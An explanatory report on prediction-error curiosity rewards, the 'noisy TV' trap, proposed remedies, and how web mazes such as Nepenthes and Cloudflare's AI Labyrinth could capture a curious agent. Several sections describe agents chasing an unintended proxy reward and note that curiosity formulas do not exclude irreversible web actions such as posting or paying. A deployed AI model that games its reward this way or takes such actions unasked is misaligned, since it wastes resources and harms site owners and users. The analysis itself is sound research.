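# Where prediction-error curiosity leads an autonomous agent on the open internet

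## Curiosity as a reward, and what changes on the open web

In machine learning, a curiosity reward is a number that an agent computes from its own experience and learns to increase, separate from any score for success at a task. Researchers also call it an intrinsic reward. In its oldest form, the number is the agent's prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected to observe and what it observed. Most research on these rewards uses video games and simulated mazes. The open web is a very different environment, and there is little direct evidence about what an agent with the same reward and a web browser would read and do there.

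### How an agent learns, and why rewards run short

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly receives an observation, such as a frame of a game or a screenshot of a web page, and chooses an action. It then receives the next observation and a reward, which is a single number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. As the agent gains experience, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward, whether immediately or many steps later, become more likely. The agent needs no description of its task, because whatever produces the reward defines the task for the learning algorithm.

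An agent struggles to learn when its reward is nearly always zero. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used a level of the shooting game Doom with nine rooms joined by corridors, where the only reward was +1 for finding a vest. From the farthest room, even a perfect player needs about 350 steps to reach it. An agent that begins by pressing keys at random will hardly ever get there, and until it does, the learning algorithm has no reward to learn from. A curiosity reward gives it some reward at almost every step, so it can start learning before the agent finds the vest.

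Curiosity can replace the task reward entirely. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 54 games and simulations with curiosity as the only reward. One agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, and one version of the method scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games.

### The formula

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) restates an idea he had published shortly before, which is to reward the agent whenever its world model predicts wrongly. The world model is the part of the agent that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. Because it trains on the same experience, the reward for a situation shrinks as the predictions improve. Schmidhuber called this boredom, and it leads the agent to move on to whatever it still predicts badly.

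Pathak's group gave the idea the form that most later work builds on:

reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The features are a list of numbers that a neural network extracts from an observation. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two lists. The constant η sets the scale.

Pathak and colleagues measure prediction error in learned features rather than raw pixels. They give the example of an agent watching leaves in a breeze. It can never predict where each leaf will be, so the pixel error stays high and the agent keeps watching. To avoid this, they train the feature network to predict which action the agent took between two successive observations. The leaves don't help with that prediction, so the training doesn't push the network to represent them. The features should keep what the agent controls,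 as well as things it can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

This filter would probably protect the agent less on the web, though that is an inference, because the filter was tested in two games. A banner advert that rotates by itself is like the leaves. But a page of random text that opens when the agent clicks a link is a consequence of the agent's own action, so the features may well keep some of it.

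A more general version, which Burda and colleagues use, is the surprisal:

reward = −log p(next observation, given the current observation and the action)

Here p is the probability the world model assigned to the outcome that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the reward is measured in bits. It is 0 bits for an outcome the model was certain of, 1 bit for one it gave an even chance, and 10 bits for one it gave a one-in-1,024 chance. The squared distance is a special case. If the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width σ around its best guess, then −log p equals the squared distance divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so η corresponds to 1/σ².

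### Two links

Suppose an agent's start page has two links. "Shuffle" opens one of eight pages with equal probability, and "Archive" always opens the same one of those eight. The features are eight numbers, one per page, with a 1 for the page that opened and 0 for the rest. The world model keeps a separate tally for each link, which starts at one for every page and goes up by one each time the link opens that page. A page's predicted probability is its share of the link's total count. Setting η to 2 makes the first formula equal to the squared distance.

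| Click on the link | Archive: surprisal | Archive: squared distance | Shuffle: average surprisal | Shuffle: average squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 3.00 bits | 0.875 | 3 bits | 0.875 |
| 2nd | 2.17 bits | 0.69 | about 3 bits | about 0.88 |
| 10th | 0.77 bits | 0.19 | about 3 bits | about 0.9 |
| 100th | 0.10 bits | 0.005 | about 3 bits | about 0.88 |

Both links give the same reward on the first click. A hundred clicks on Archive yield about 35 bits in total, most of them early, while a hundred on Shuffle yield a little more than 300, and the next hundred will yield about as much again. An agent that maximises this reward ends up on Shuffle, where it learns nothing because the model's initial estimate of one in eight was already right.

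### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

The uncertainty about Archive was reducible: more data removed it. The literature calls this epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty about Shuffle is irreducible, or aleatoric, because no amount of data tells the agent which page comes next. Surprisal adds the two together. For a source with true probabilities p and a model that forecasts q, the average reward is

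average surprisal = H(p) + D(p, q)

where H(p), the entropy, is the average surprisal under the true probabilities, and D(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecast is from them. Learning drives D to zero and leaves H where it was. So a perfect model of a random source still earns the source's entropy on every visit, and Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy. Eight equally likely pages pay 3 bits a click for ever; 1,024 would pay 10. The squared distance has a floor too, the variance of the features, which is the 0.875 in the table.

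Such a source of endlessly rewarding randomness is called a stochastic trap, or "noisy TV", after a television showing static. Schmidhuber pointed out the flaw himself in 1991 and proposed rewarding learning progress, the fall in prediction error, instead of the error itself. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), he described as optimistic his first formula's assumption that a predictor improves wherever its error is high. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes some later bonuses for the same reason: they may not fade with familiarity because they mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

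*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that a surprisal reward can lead an agent to choose noise over information even if it already draws the correct conclusions from its evidence. In the paper's example, a machine's alarm will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display dark. Play never reveals this but keeps the display running, with colours that follow a coin the agent already knows is fair. The first observation gives an average reward of 2 bits in either mode. After that, the running display gives 1 bit at every refresh and the dark one gives nothing. Every policy that maximises the surprisal reward therefore chooses play, at whatever rate the agent discounts future reward.

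An agent can fall into the same trap without any randomness, and on the web this may matter more than true randomness. Burda and colleagues note that the cause can be a weak learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the environment. An agent would keep making errors on tomorrow's headlines and on encrypted text, although the headlines are not purely random and the text is fully determined by its key and message. What counts as noise therefore depends partly on the agent's model. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) describes an irreducible "noise floor" under the prediction error, and a higher practical floor for models of limited size, which also includes error that a better model could eliminate through learning.

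### How the web differs from a game

Boredom works well in a game partly because a game is finite. Once the world model learns to predict one level, the reward pushes the agent to the next. *ScreenExplorer* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the content of graphical interfaces as changing and the number of possible screens as virtually unbounded. A news site, for example, differs from one visit to the next. An agent on the open web could therefore keep finding new prediction error indefinitely without staying on any subject long enough to understand it.

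It is also less obvious what the agent should predict. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, point out that settings like the web rarely reduce to tidy states, that the possible actions are open-ended, and that nothing in the environment fixes the target of prediction. The designer's choice of target affects how the agent behaves. If the world model assigns a probability to the full text of a page, surprisal is summed over the words, so a long page gives a larger reward than a short one that is equally hard to predict per word. Averaging over words removes this preference for long pages.

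The open web also has other people and programs that respond to the agent. People reply to comments, chatbots answer messages, and moderators step in. The feature filter would not screen them out because, like the other driver's car, they can affect the agent.

Some people write web pages to exploit visitors. Game designers mostly work in the player's interest, and Burda and colleagues suggest that the curiosity reward matches game scores as well as it does because designers lay out levels to lead players onward. Web publishers also lead visitors onward, but often to earn advertising money and sometimes to commit fraud. Anyone who knew that an agent was rewarded for prediction error could keep it on a page with random text, which costs almost nothing to generate.

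Some actions on the web are irreversible. *WebWorld* (2026), which trained a model to simulate websites, collected data with an agent that was prompted to explore "out of curiosity" but not rewarded for curiosity. The prompt also forbade submitting forms, posting, paying, deleting, registering and logging in. These are reasonable examples of irreversible or sensitive actions, and the formula for a curiosity reward does not exclude them.

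Finally, the web does not reset. When a game agent dies, it returns to the start. Burda and colleagues found that their agents avoided dying because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so their apparent caution was a by-product of the reset. Online, a serious mistake may lead somewhere unfamiliar, such as a suspended account or an angry message, and the same formula would then reward the mistake. This is a small inference from the game results. Schmidhuber described an agent with "just one life" and no repeatable trials, which is closer to the web, but in the same paper set aside the worry that "curiosity may kill the cat".

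### The nearest published run

Nobody appears to have published a long, unbroken run of an agent on the live web with prediction error as its only reward. *ScreenExplorer* comes closest. Niu and colleagues trained a vision-language model with three billion parameters to operate a Linux desktop by mouse and keyboard. A world model predicted the next screen, and the agent's reward was higher the less the actual screen resembled the prediction. Other parts of the reward encouraged large changes on the screen, variety over the episode, and sensible descriptions of what the agent was doing. The agents opened apple.com, Amazon listings and Tencent News headlines, which suggests a live connection, though the paper does not confirm it. Each episode lasted ten actions and began from the same desktop.

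The agents became stuck, which Niu and colleagues identify as the noisy-TV problem, giving as examples clicking the first news item and opening video sites. This is the best direct evidence that ordinary web content can trap an agent, but it does not isolate prediction error, because a video also earns the reward for screen changes. In one variant, they kept only the world-model reward, and the agent learned to operate the desktop but explored less well than the one with the full reward. In the main run, the world model's error dipped slightly and then fluctuated at a high level. They interpret this as sustained curiosity, but a world model that was failing to learn its surroundings would produce the same curve.

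Ten actions are too few to show where such an agent settles, so the rest of the evidence must come from substitutes. Game experiments are good evidence about incentives because they use the actual reward formulas over very long training runs, and the calculation that keeps an agent in front of a television in a maze is the same in a browser. The experiments are poor evidence about how often an agent would find something like that television on the web, and about anything that involves people.

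Agents that explore websites see pages like those on the open web, but often on isolated sites and with a reward other than prediction error. For example, *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) covers 86 web applications and rewards an agent for triggering program code it had not triggered before. Under that reward, a Shuffle link would stop earning a reward once its code had run, however random the pages. Language-model agents can already use the web, but most have no curiosity reward, and Amayuelas and colleagues deny that current ones count as curious. Proofs about idealised agents are exact but assume computing power that no real system has. Public claims that a curious AI would be safe are arguments, unsupported by any experiment that resembles the open web.

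## A television in a maze: agents stuck on random noise

Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-TV problem in their game experiments, so in 2018 they built an environment to produce it. They started from a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent began in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It got a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent did not find the goal in any trial with that reward alone, but it typically learned to reach the goal every time when they added a curiosity reward.

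They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, whether they measured prediction error in features trained to identify the agent's actions or in the outputs of a fixed network with random weights. In some runs, the agent still came to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

Those recoveries are probably weak evidence of how an agent with only a curiosity reward would behave. The maze agent also had a task reward, which could pull it away from the television once it had found the goal a few times. The paper's curves average three runs by default, so it is also unclear how often agents recover.

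Random noise had already trapped a curious agent in an ordinary game. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, noticed this in a published video of an agent playing *Bank Heist*, a game in which the player drives around mazes robbing banks. Leaving through the side of the screen moves the banks randomly. The agent kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite. It couldn't predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode, so its prediction error stayed high. A social media feed that reshuffles on every reload has the same structure and might also trap an agent, though nobody has tested this.

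### Noise that the agent triggers

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish state noise, such as a television that is already on, from action-triggered noise, such as a television the agent controls with a remote. On the web, a live share-price ticker would be an example of the first and a feed that reshuffles on reload would be an example of the second, though these parallels are inferences.

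The feature filter described earlier uses a method called inverse dynamics, which keeps the information that helps identify the agent's last action. It works only against state noise, such as a screen that flickers regardless of what the agent does.

Suppose the agent can change the channel. If the picture switches from a football match to a weather map, the agent almost certainly pressed the button. The features must keep enough of both pictures to show that they differ, so that the button press can be inferred. The world model must predict those features before the channel changes, but the new channel is random, so the prediction error stays high. The agent receives that error as reward whenever it presses the button.

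Hou and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a car in a valley. They added a control that freezes the car and replaces its position and speed readings with random numbers. An agent using inverse-dynamics features visited 91% of the 100 tracked regions without this control and 13% with it, the largest fall among the seven methods tested. The setup exaggerates the damage somewhat, because the car can't explore while it is frozen.

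These features can also fail when nothing is random. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, tested agents in chains of rooms where the agent sees only a small area in front of it. Turning reveals things that were not in the previous view, so the world model can't predict them however long it trains. If the features keep the layout of the room, a turn is also easy to recognise from the views before and after. The agent therefore kept getting a curiosity reward for turning. The reward helped it find the goal in mazes of three and four rooms, but with six rooms it did hardly better than an agent without one.

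A browser also gives a partial view, showing one screen of one page at a time, and most clicks reveal something that was not visible before. An agent with these features could presumably earn a steady reward just for clicking, even on a site with no random content.

### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's remedy, learning progress, needs a way to measure the fall in error. In the one-step version that Bhaskara and Wang test, the world model predicts an observation, trains on it once, and then predicts it again:

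reward = error before the update − error after the update

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) gives the same idea in terms of probabilities:

reward = log p(observation, under the updated model) − log p(observation, under the previous model)

A model that has finished learning a random source has nothing more to gain from it, so the reward falls to zero.

However, this version tests the model on the very observation it has just trained on. The two links from the previous section, Archive with its one fixed page and Shuffle with its eight random ones, show why this matters. The one-step rewards are:

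| Click on the link | Archive: learning progress | Shuffle: average learning progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0.83 bits | 0.83 bits |
| 2nd | 0.43 bits | 0.80 bits |
| 10th | 0.055 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 100th | 0.001 bits | 0.10 bits |

From the second click onward, Shuffle gives the agent more reward than Archive. After the first click on Shuffle, the model raises the probability of the page that opened from 1/8 to 2/9, and the agent receives a reward of 0.83 bits. But that page is no more likely to open next time, so the update has made the model slightly worse. The total reward from Archive can never exceed 3 bits. The reward for each click on Shuffle is roughly inversely proportional to the number of clicks so far, so it falls slowly enough that the total grows without limit.

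This is still a large improvement on surprisal, which gives a reward of about 3 bits for every click on Shuffle. The method may work less well in a neural network with a constant learning rate, because the network keeps adjusting to each new random page by about the same amount. Testing the updated model on fresh pages would remove the false reward. Averaged over all eight pages, the model's predictions for Shuffle never get better than they were at the start, so the agent would get no reward overall.

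Agents built on language models face a further obstacle in measuring learning progress. During a session, these models can learn from the text in front of them without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* argues that such a model's prediction errors are not, in general, enough to calculate its learning progress. The formula needs the updated model's error on something it has already seen, which its ordinary predictions don't provide.

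### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues took a different approach, which they call an aleatoric mapping agent. Its world model outputs two things for each number in the next observation: a best guess, and a variance, which says how far off it expects the guess to be. The agent subtracts the expected error from the actual error:

reward = squared prediction error − w × total predicted variance

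The constant w sets how much to subtract. The network learns both outputs by minimising this loss for each number:

loss = squared error ÷ variance + b × log(variance)

The first term allows the network to reduce its loss on unpredictable content by predicting a large variance. The second increases the loss as the predicted variance grows, so the network doesn't predict large variances everywhere. For a given average squared error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals that average divided by b. If b and w are both 1, the subtraction cancels the average reward for pure noise. If b is 10 and w is still 1, the predicted variance is only a tenth of the average squared error, and the agent keeps 90% of the reward for watching noise.

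The results depended heavily on b. In one test, an extra action filled about half of the agent's next view with random values. With w at 1, Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted the new states that the agent visited:

| Setting of b | Without the noisy TV | With the noisy TV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 3 |

The formula predicts the failure at 10. The failure at 1 is more worrying, because the subtraction should cancel the noise on average. Mavor-Parker's group blame the sparse observations in this environment, which made the network less likely to predict a high variance. Another possible cause is that they set negative rewards to zero. Unusually large errors then still earn a reward, but unusually small ones no longer offset it, so noise is rewarded on average.

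The method did better in *Super Mario Bros.*, where b = 1 worked. With a noisy TV added, it outperformed both inverse-dynamics curiosity and random network distillation, a novelty bonus that had beaten it without the TV. But a designer would struggle to choose b without knowing in advance what the agent will meet, and a web agent would need a single setting that worked for text, video and price charts. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that variance estimates can be unreliable on data unlike the training data, which an exploring agent meets all the time.

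### Comparing against an expected error

Learning progress monitoring, the method of Hou and colleagues, avoids the false reward on Shuffle. It trains a second network, the error model, to predict how large the world model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is:

reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

The error is the mean squared error. Because of the logarithm, halving it gives a reward of about 0.69, whether it falls from 0.50 to 0.25 or from 0.02 to 0.01. The current model makes its prediction before it trains on the new observation, so the agent gets no reward for memorising the page it has just seen. For unchanging static, the two terms are equal on average, so the average reward is zero.

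Hou and colleagues prove a link between this reward and information gain, which measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about its environment. If the noise follows a bell curve of fixed width and some other conditions hold, the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and it is zero when the gain is zero. This inequality allows a large reward for a small gain, so it doesn't establish their claim that the reward is a monotone indicator of information gain.

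The experiments with learning progress monitoring are encouraging. In a test with handwritten digits, its rewards for predictable and random images both reached zero after about 150 steps. The aleatoric mapping agent's rewards took about 400 steps, and until then they could have drawn an agent to the random images. In a maze with 2,176 positions, an agent using learning progress monitoring visited about 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when doing nothing brought up a random photograph.

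In the car simulation, its coverage fell only from 77% to 67% when the noise control was available, while the aleatoric mapping agent's fell from 33% to 13%. Without noise, though, it trailed several methods that covered more than 80%, including inverse-dynamics curiosity at 91%.

Curiosity-Critic, the method of Bhaskara and Wang, starts from a more ambitious goal. They want to reward the agent for reducing the world model's error on everything it has visited so far. Calculating this directly would mean rerunning the model on the agent's whole history at every step, but most of the sum cancels. Suppose the error on a page is 5 when the agent opens it, and later training reduces it to 3, then 2, then 1. The reductions are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, the first error minus the last. If future rewards count as much as immediate ones, the reward for each visit is therefore:

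reward = error now − error at the end of training

The final error is unknown in advance, so another network, the critic, estimates it. The critic trains on the error that remains after each update, and it combines what it learns from similar situations. The older rewards are special cases of the formula. The reward is plain prediction error if the estimate is always zero, and one-step learning progress if the estimate is the error after a single update.

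### The grid test

Bhaskara and Wang compared these rewards on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same image, made of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the right half shows 200 new random pixels at every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and takes 35,000 steps. The score is the world model's average error on the left half, where an error of about 7.07 is what a model would get by guessing halfway between black and white for every pixel. The results are averages over five runs:

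| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic told the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic, lookup table | 1.91 | 32% |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 | 53% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32% |
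| Visit count | 5.59 | 59% |
| Random network distillation, given the image | 6.84 | 1% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error had abandoned the learnable half by step 15,000, and its world model ended up no better than guessing. One-step learning progress did much better, but still worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang explain that a single update can greatly reduce the error on any cell, including a noisy one, as it does on the Shuffle link. Random movement also does well here because the grid has no walls and the learnable half is next to the starting point. They expect random movement to do far worse in a maze.

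Time spent in the learnable half does not fully explain the scores. The agent with a visit-count reward spent more time there than the random agent, yet its error was more than twice as high. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the higher error to time wasted on noisy cells, but that doesn't fit those figures. The order of the visits may also matter, since the world model trains only on the latest cell and could forget earlier ones.

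The test is also unusually easy for the critic. The best prediction for a random pixel is one half, which is wrong by exactly one half whether the pixel is black or white. The error on the noisy side is therefore about 7.07 at every visit, and the critic only has to learn that constant. It came within 5% of it by step 400. Most real noise is less regular. A share price may barely move for hours and then jump, and because this experiment also set negative rewards to zero, such jumps could still reward the agent. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method beyond the grid.

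### Novelty bonuses in a noisy room

An agent rewarded for novelty instead of prediction error can still get stuck on random noise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a four-room maze in which one room added a random number to the agent's observation at every step. An agent with a novelty bonus and a reward for reaching a goal spent two to four times longer in the noisy room than an agent that only headed for places resembling the goal, and it continued to do so after finding the goal.

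This compares two different algorithms, so it doesn't show how much extra time the noise made the novelty agent spend in that room. Coverage gives some indication. Without noise, the novelty agent visited 82% of the maze's states and the goal-driven agent visited 90%. When the random number created many extra states, the novelty agent visited 91% and the goal-driven agent 36%. The noise did limited harm to the novelty agent's success rate on the task, which started at 90% and fell by about 11%.

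The designer's choice of input for the bonus determines what counts as new. In the grid test, random network distillation did fairly well when its input was the agent's position and failed almost completely when its input was the image. On the web, the equivalent choice would be between a page's address and its content. The grid result suggests that a bonus based on addresses should fade as the agent reloads a shuffled feed, while one based on content could treat every reload as new.

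Viteri and colleagues prove a similar result in their alarm example for a count-based novelty bonus, which depends on how often the agent has seen each observation. Over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus chooses the mode with the random display and gives up the chance to learn whether the alarm will ring.

One newer method appears to cope with random noise. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent that learns how states follow one another over time covered an entire 256-by-256 grid, despite a region of random colours. Covering the grid meant visiting the noisy cells too, and the result doesn't show how long the agent stayed there.

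### Slow learning and drifting noise

All the repairs depend on judging from limited experience whether an error will eventually fall, which is difficult when learning is slow. Blad and colleagues point out that a network's error can stay level for a long time and then drop suddenly, or rise for a while before it improves. Learning progress is zero during the plateau and negative during the rise, so an agent could give up on a difficult subject just before it began to understand it. The critic has a similar weakness, because it trains on the error left after each update. When a page is learnable but slow to learn, that error stays high and the page looks like noise, so the agent has little reason to return and correct the estimate.

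Blad's group proposes basing the reward on changes to the world model's weights instead of its prediction error. Each observation pushes the weights in some direction during training. Random noise pushes them in a different direction each time, so its pushes cancel out in a running average, while learnable material keeps pushing them the same way. To compute the reward, the group multiplies the latest push on each weight by the running average of pushes on that weight, takes the absolute value, adjusts for scale, and adds up the results.

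Blad and colleagues tested the new reward on four groups of images whose labels were 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error heavily favoured the noisiest group. With the new reward, the agent sampled all four almost equally, so it neither favoured nor avoided noise. A version of the learning-progress reward based on changes in each group's average error also kept the agent from favouring noise, but its estimates were unstable and the model learned more slowly. In the six-room maze, the new reward restored the exploration that inverse-dynamics curiosity had lost. Blad and colleagues did not test it on a subject with a long plateau, although such plateaus were part of their reason for proposing it.

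Drifting noise causes the opposite mistake. Blad and colleagues note that noise can change over time because the agent's behaviour changes what it sees. Their method requires only that noise has no consistent direction over the period of the running average. A source that drifts slowly in one direction would fail that condition.

Drift could keep rewarding an agent. Suppose, for example, that the typical size of a share's price movements changes every night. Each morning the world model's error jumps from 2 to 5, and by noon the model has adapted and the error is back to 2. One-step learning progress compares the model's error only before and after each update, so it rewards the recovery but leaves out the jump. The agent receives a total reward of about 3 every day, although its predictions are no better at the end of the month than at the start. Learning progress monitoring counts the jump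 as a negative reward, which should roughly cancel the gain unless the designer sets negative rewards to zero.

No experiment described here tests this kind of drift on real web pages. But prices, headlines and popular topics all change in this way, so an agent that has learned to ignore static might still keep returning to a price ticker it cannot predict.

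## Websites that generate pages without end

A share-price ticker stays at one address, which an agent can learn to avoid. Some websites keep generating new addresses as well as new content, so a program that follows links can open new pages there for as long as it runs. Web archivists call these sites crawler traps. A crawler is a program that downloads a page, downloads the pages it links to, and repeats the process. Crawlers have no curiosity reward, but enormous numbers of them visit the live web, so their encounters with these sites are the best available evidence of how much endless material a curious agent would meet.

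### Accidental traps

The classic example is a calendar with a "Next Month" link, which a crawler can follow forever. *To infinity and beyond?* (Hoffman, 2008), a notice from Google to website owners, also describes shops that let customers filter clothes by category, price, colour, brand and style. With ten settings for each filter, a shop would have 100,000 addresses for the same clothes. Other sites write a visitor's session ID into every link. According to Search Engine Journal, a search engine's crawler sends requests from many computers and receives many different IDs, so it finds the same pages again at addresses that look new.

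These traps mostly repeat old content. An agent rewarded for prediction error should leave a calendar quickly, because after a few empty months its world model can predict the next one. An agent with a novelty bonus based on addresses would carry on, because it has never visited next month's address. Content is therefore the safer input for a novelty bonus on a calendar, whereas the address was safer for a feed that reshuffles on reload.

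Accidental traps can be very large. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) describes the one at git.kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux kernel. The code's history has about 1.48 million recorded changes, and the site holds about 922 versions of the project that mostly share that history. A scraper can therefore request several billion valid addresses and get the same changes over and over. Scrapers do this, sending the site about 6 million requests a day for random changes. Ryabitsev estimates that only about 2% of the site's traffic is legitimate.

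### Mazes built for AI crawlers

In January 2025, a pseudonymous developer called Aaron B released Nepenthes, a free program that deliberately traps AI training bots. It generates text with a Markov chain, which records which words follow which in a source text, then picks each new word at random from the recorded options. One website owner used Homer's *Iliad* as the source (*Nepenthes tarpit*, 2025). The result is plausible for a few words at a time. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a page with the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, every link on a page leads back into the maze, and the pages are designed to load slowly.

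Nepenthes catches any program that follows a link into it. Site owners can use robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should leave alone, to keep out crawlers that follow it. The documentation for Iocaine, a similar tool, instead describes a set-up in which a program in front of the website sends generated pages to AI crawlers and the real site to everyone else.

Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than 20% of the web by its own count, launched AI Labyrinth in March 2025. An open-source language model produces a varied list of topics, then writes pages about them. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that the company stores these pages in advance and bases them on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. It then adds links to them on its customers' real pages. People can't see the links, and only suspected scrapers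 receive them. Cloudflare reasons that no human would go four links deep into these pages, so it treats any visitor that does as a bot.

Cloudflare still offered the service in August 2026, when it last updated its documentation. According to Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* page, the hidden links carry a "nofollow" tag, so crawlers that respect such instructions stay out. Cloudflare records details of the crawlers that follow the links and uses them to protect every customer who blocks AI bots. A curious agent that navigates by screenshot would presumably never notice the links. One that reads the page's code could follow them, and might then be blocked from many other websites.

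There is little evidence of how many visitors these tools trap. Cloudflare counted more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers in March 2025, but it doesn't appear to have published how many entered the Labyrinth. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that AI training accounted for 52% of crawler requests by June 2026, but they give no figure for the Labyrinth either. Aaron B told 404 Media that bots, including Google's, had requested Nepenthes pages millions of times. Zhang and colleagues independently verified that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, stored 511 copies of pages from one Nepenthes maze in the first half of 2026.

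The largest published count comes from *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026), which describes a fictitious company's website built to attract bots. The site served about a billion requests in five months, for 969 million different addresses, so nearly every request was for a page that no visitor had opened before. Silvers attributes 248 million requests to Alibaba's Qwen, 151 million to OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million to Anthropic's ClaudeBot. He deliberately did not slow or block anyone, so the site was a good test of whether large crawlers stop on their own, and these did not stop during the five months.

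The pages on this site only look random. The program turns parts of each address into the starting number for a random-number generator, which selects from lists of prepared text, so an address always produces the same page. An agent that knew the lists and the program could predict a page perfectly from its link, but one that had only read the pages would have no realistic way to work out how the address determines the text, so its prediction error would stay high.

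### Three bits per word

Suppose a curious agent enters a maze with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Each word has eight equally likely successors, and each page has 200 words. The agent knows all this, but doesn't know which eight words can follow each one. At first, every word seems equally likely to come next, so the surprisal is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits per word, and the first page gives a reward of about 2,000 bits.

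Once the agent has learnt the table of successors, it gives each of the eight words a probability of 1/8:

surprisal = −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits per word, or 600 bits per page

Further reading can't reduce this error, because the table was the only thing to learn. An agent needs to see a word about 22 times, on average, to see all eight of the words that can follow it. If the words are equally common, each appears about once every five pages, so learning the successors of a typical word takes about 110 pages, and learning the whole table takes a few hundred.

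The three main types of reward then start to differ. To measure learning progress, the agent in this example tests its model on an unseen page before and after reading each page. The novelty bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits to an address.

| Reward | 1st page | 1,000th page | Total if the agent never leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprisal | about 2,000 bits | 600 bits | unlimited |
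| Learning progress | about 27 bits | about 0 bits | 1,400 bits |
| Novelty bonus for addresses | 1 | 1 | unlimited |

The total reward for learning progress is 1,400 bits, because surprisal on a fresh page falls from 2,000 bits to 600. The novelty bonus never falls, because every page has a new address.

An agent that maximises surprisal would leave this maze for any less predictable site it knew of, and the web already has one. The Library of Babel, which Silvers lists among his inspirations, is a website with every possible page of 3,200 characters made from lower-case letters, spaces, commas and full stops. The 29 symbols are equally likely, so a page opened at random has a surprisal of 3,200 × log₂ 29, or about 15,500 bits. That is 26 times the reward for a page of the maze, though the agent would have even less to learn from it.

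Slow loading may not help the agent leave. The standard formulas count reward per action, so a page that takes a minute to arrive is worth as much as one that arrives immediately. Counting reward per second instead would make Nepenthes less attractive, but it would not help with a fast maze like the one Silvers built.

### Fluent text

A visitor to the Labyrinth might have a language model as its world model. Even if the same model wrote the pages, and the visitor knew the instructions for writing them, it could not predict every word. Language models usually choose each word at random from several candidates, so the visitor would know the right probabilities and still be surprised by the choice. This surprise is irreducible, like the 3 bits in the maze. In practice the visitor wouldn't know the instructions, so the topic of each new page would surprise it too.

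Nobody seems to have measured how predictable Labyrinth pages are. The nearest measurement is for Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues used a small language model to compute the perplexity of its text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits per token (a word or part of a word), so if eight tokens are equally likely at every step, the perplexity is 8. The median was 31 for Poison Fountain and 42 for real web text, or about 5.0 and 5.4 bits per token. Poison Fountain's text was also more predictable than real text when measured with two larger models.

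If those figures carry over, an agent with this world model and a surprisal reward would prefer ordinary web pages to both Poison Fountain and the eight-successor maze, which gives only 3 bits per word once the agent has learnt it. Real Nepenthes text might attract the agent more. After Zhang's group removed the page code, only about 1% of Nepenthes pages were predictable enough to pass their perplexity filter. But the filter used a fixed model. A world model that kept training inside the maze would gradually learn the word table, and the reward would fall to the level set by the table's randomness.

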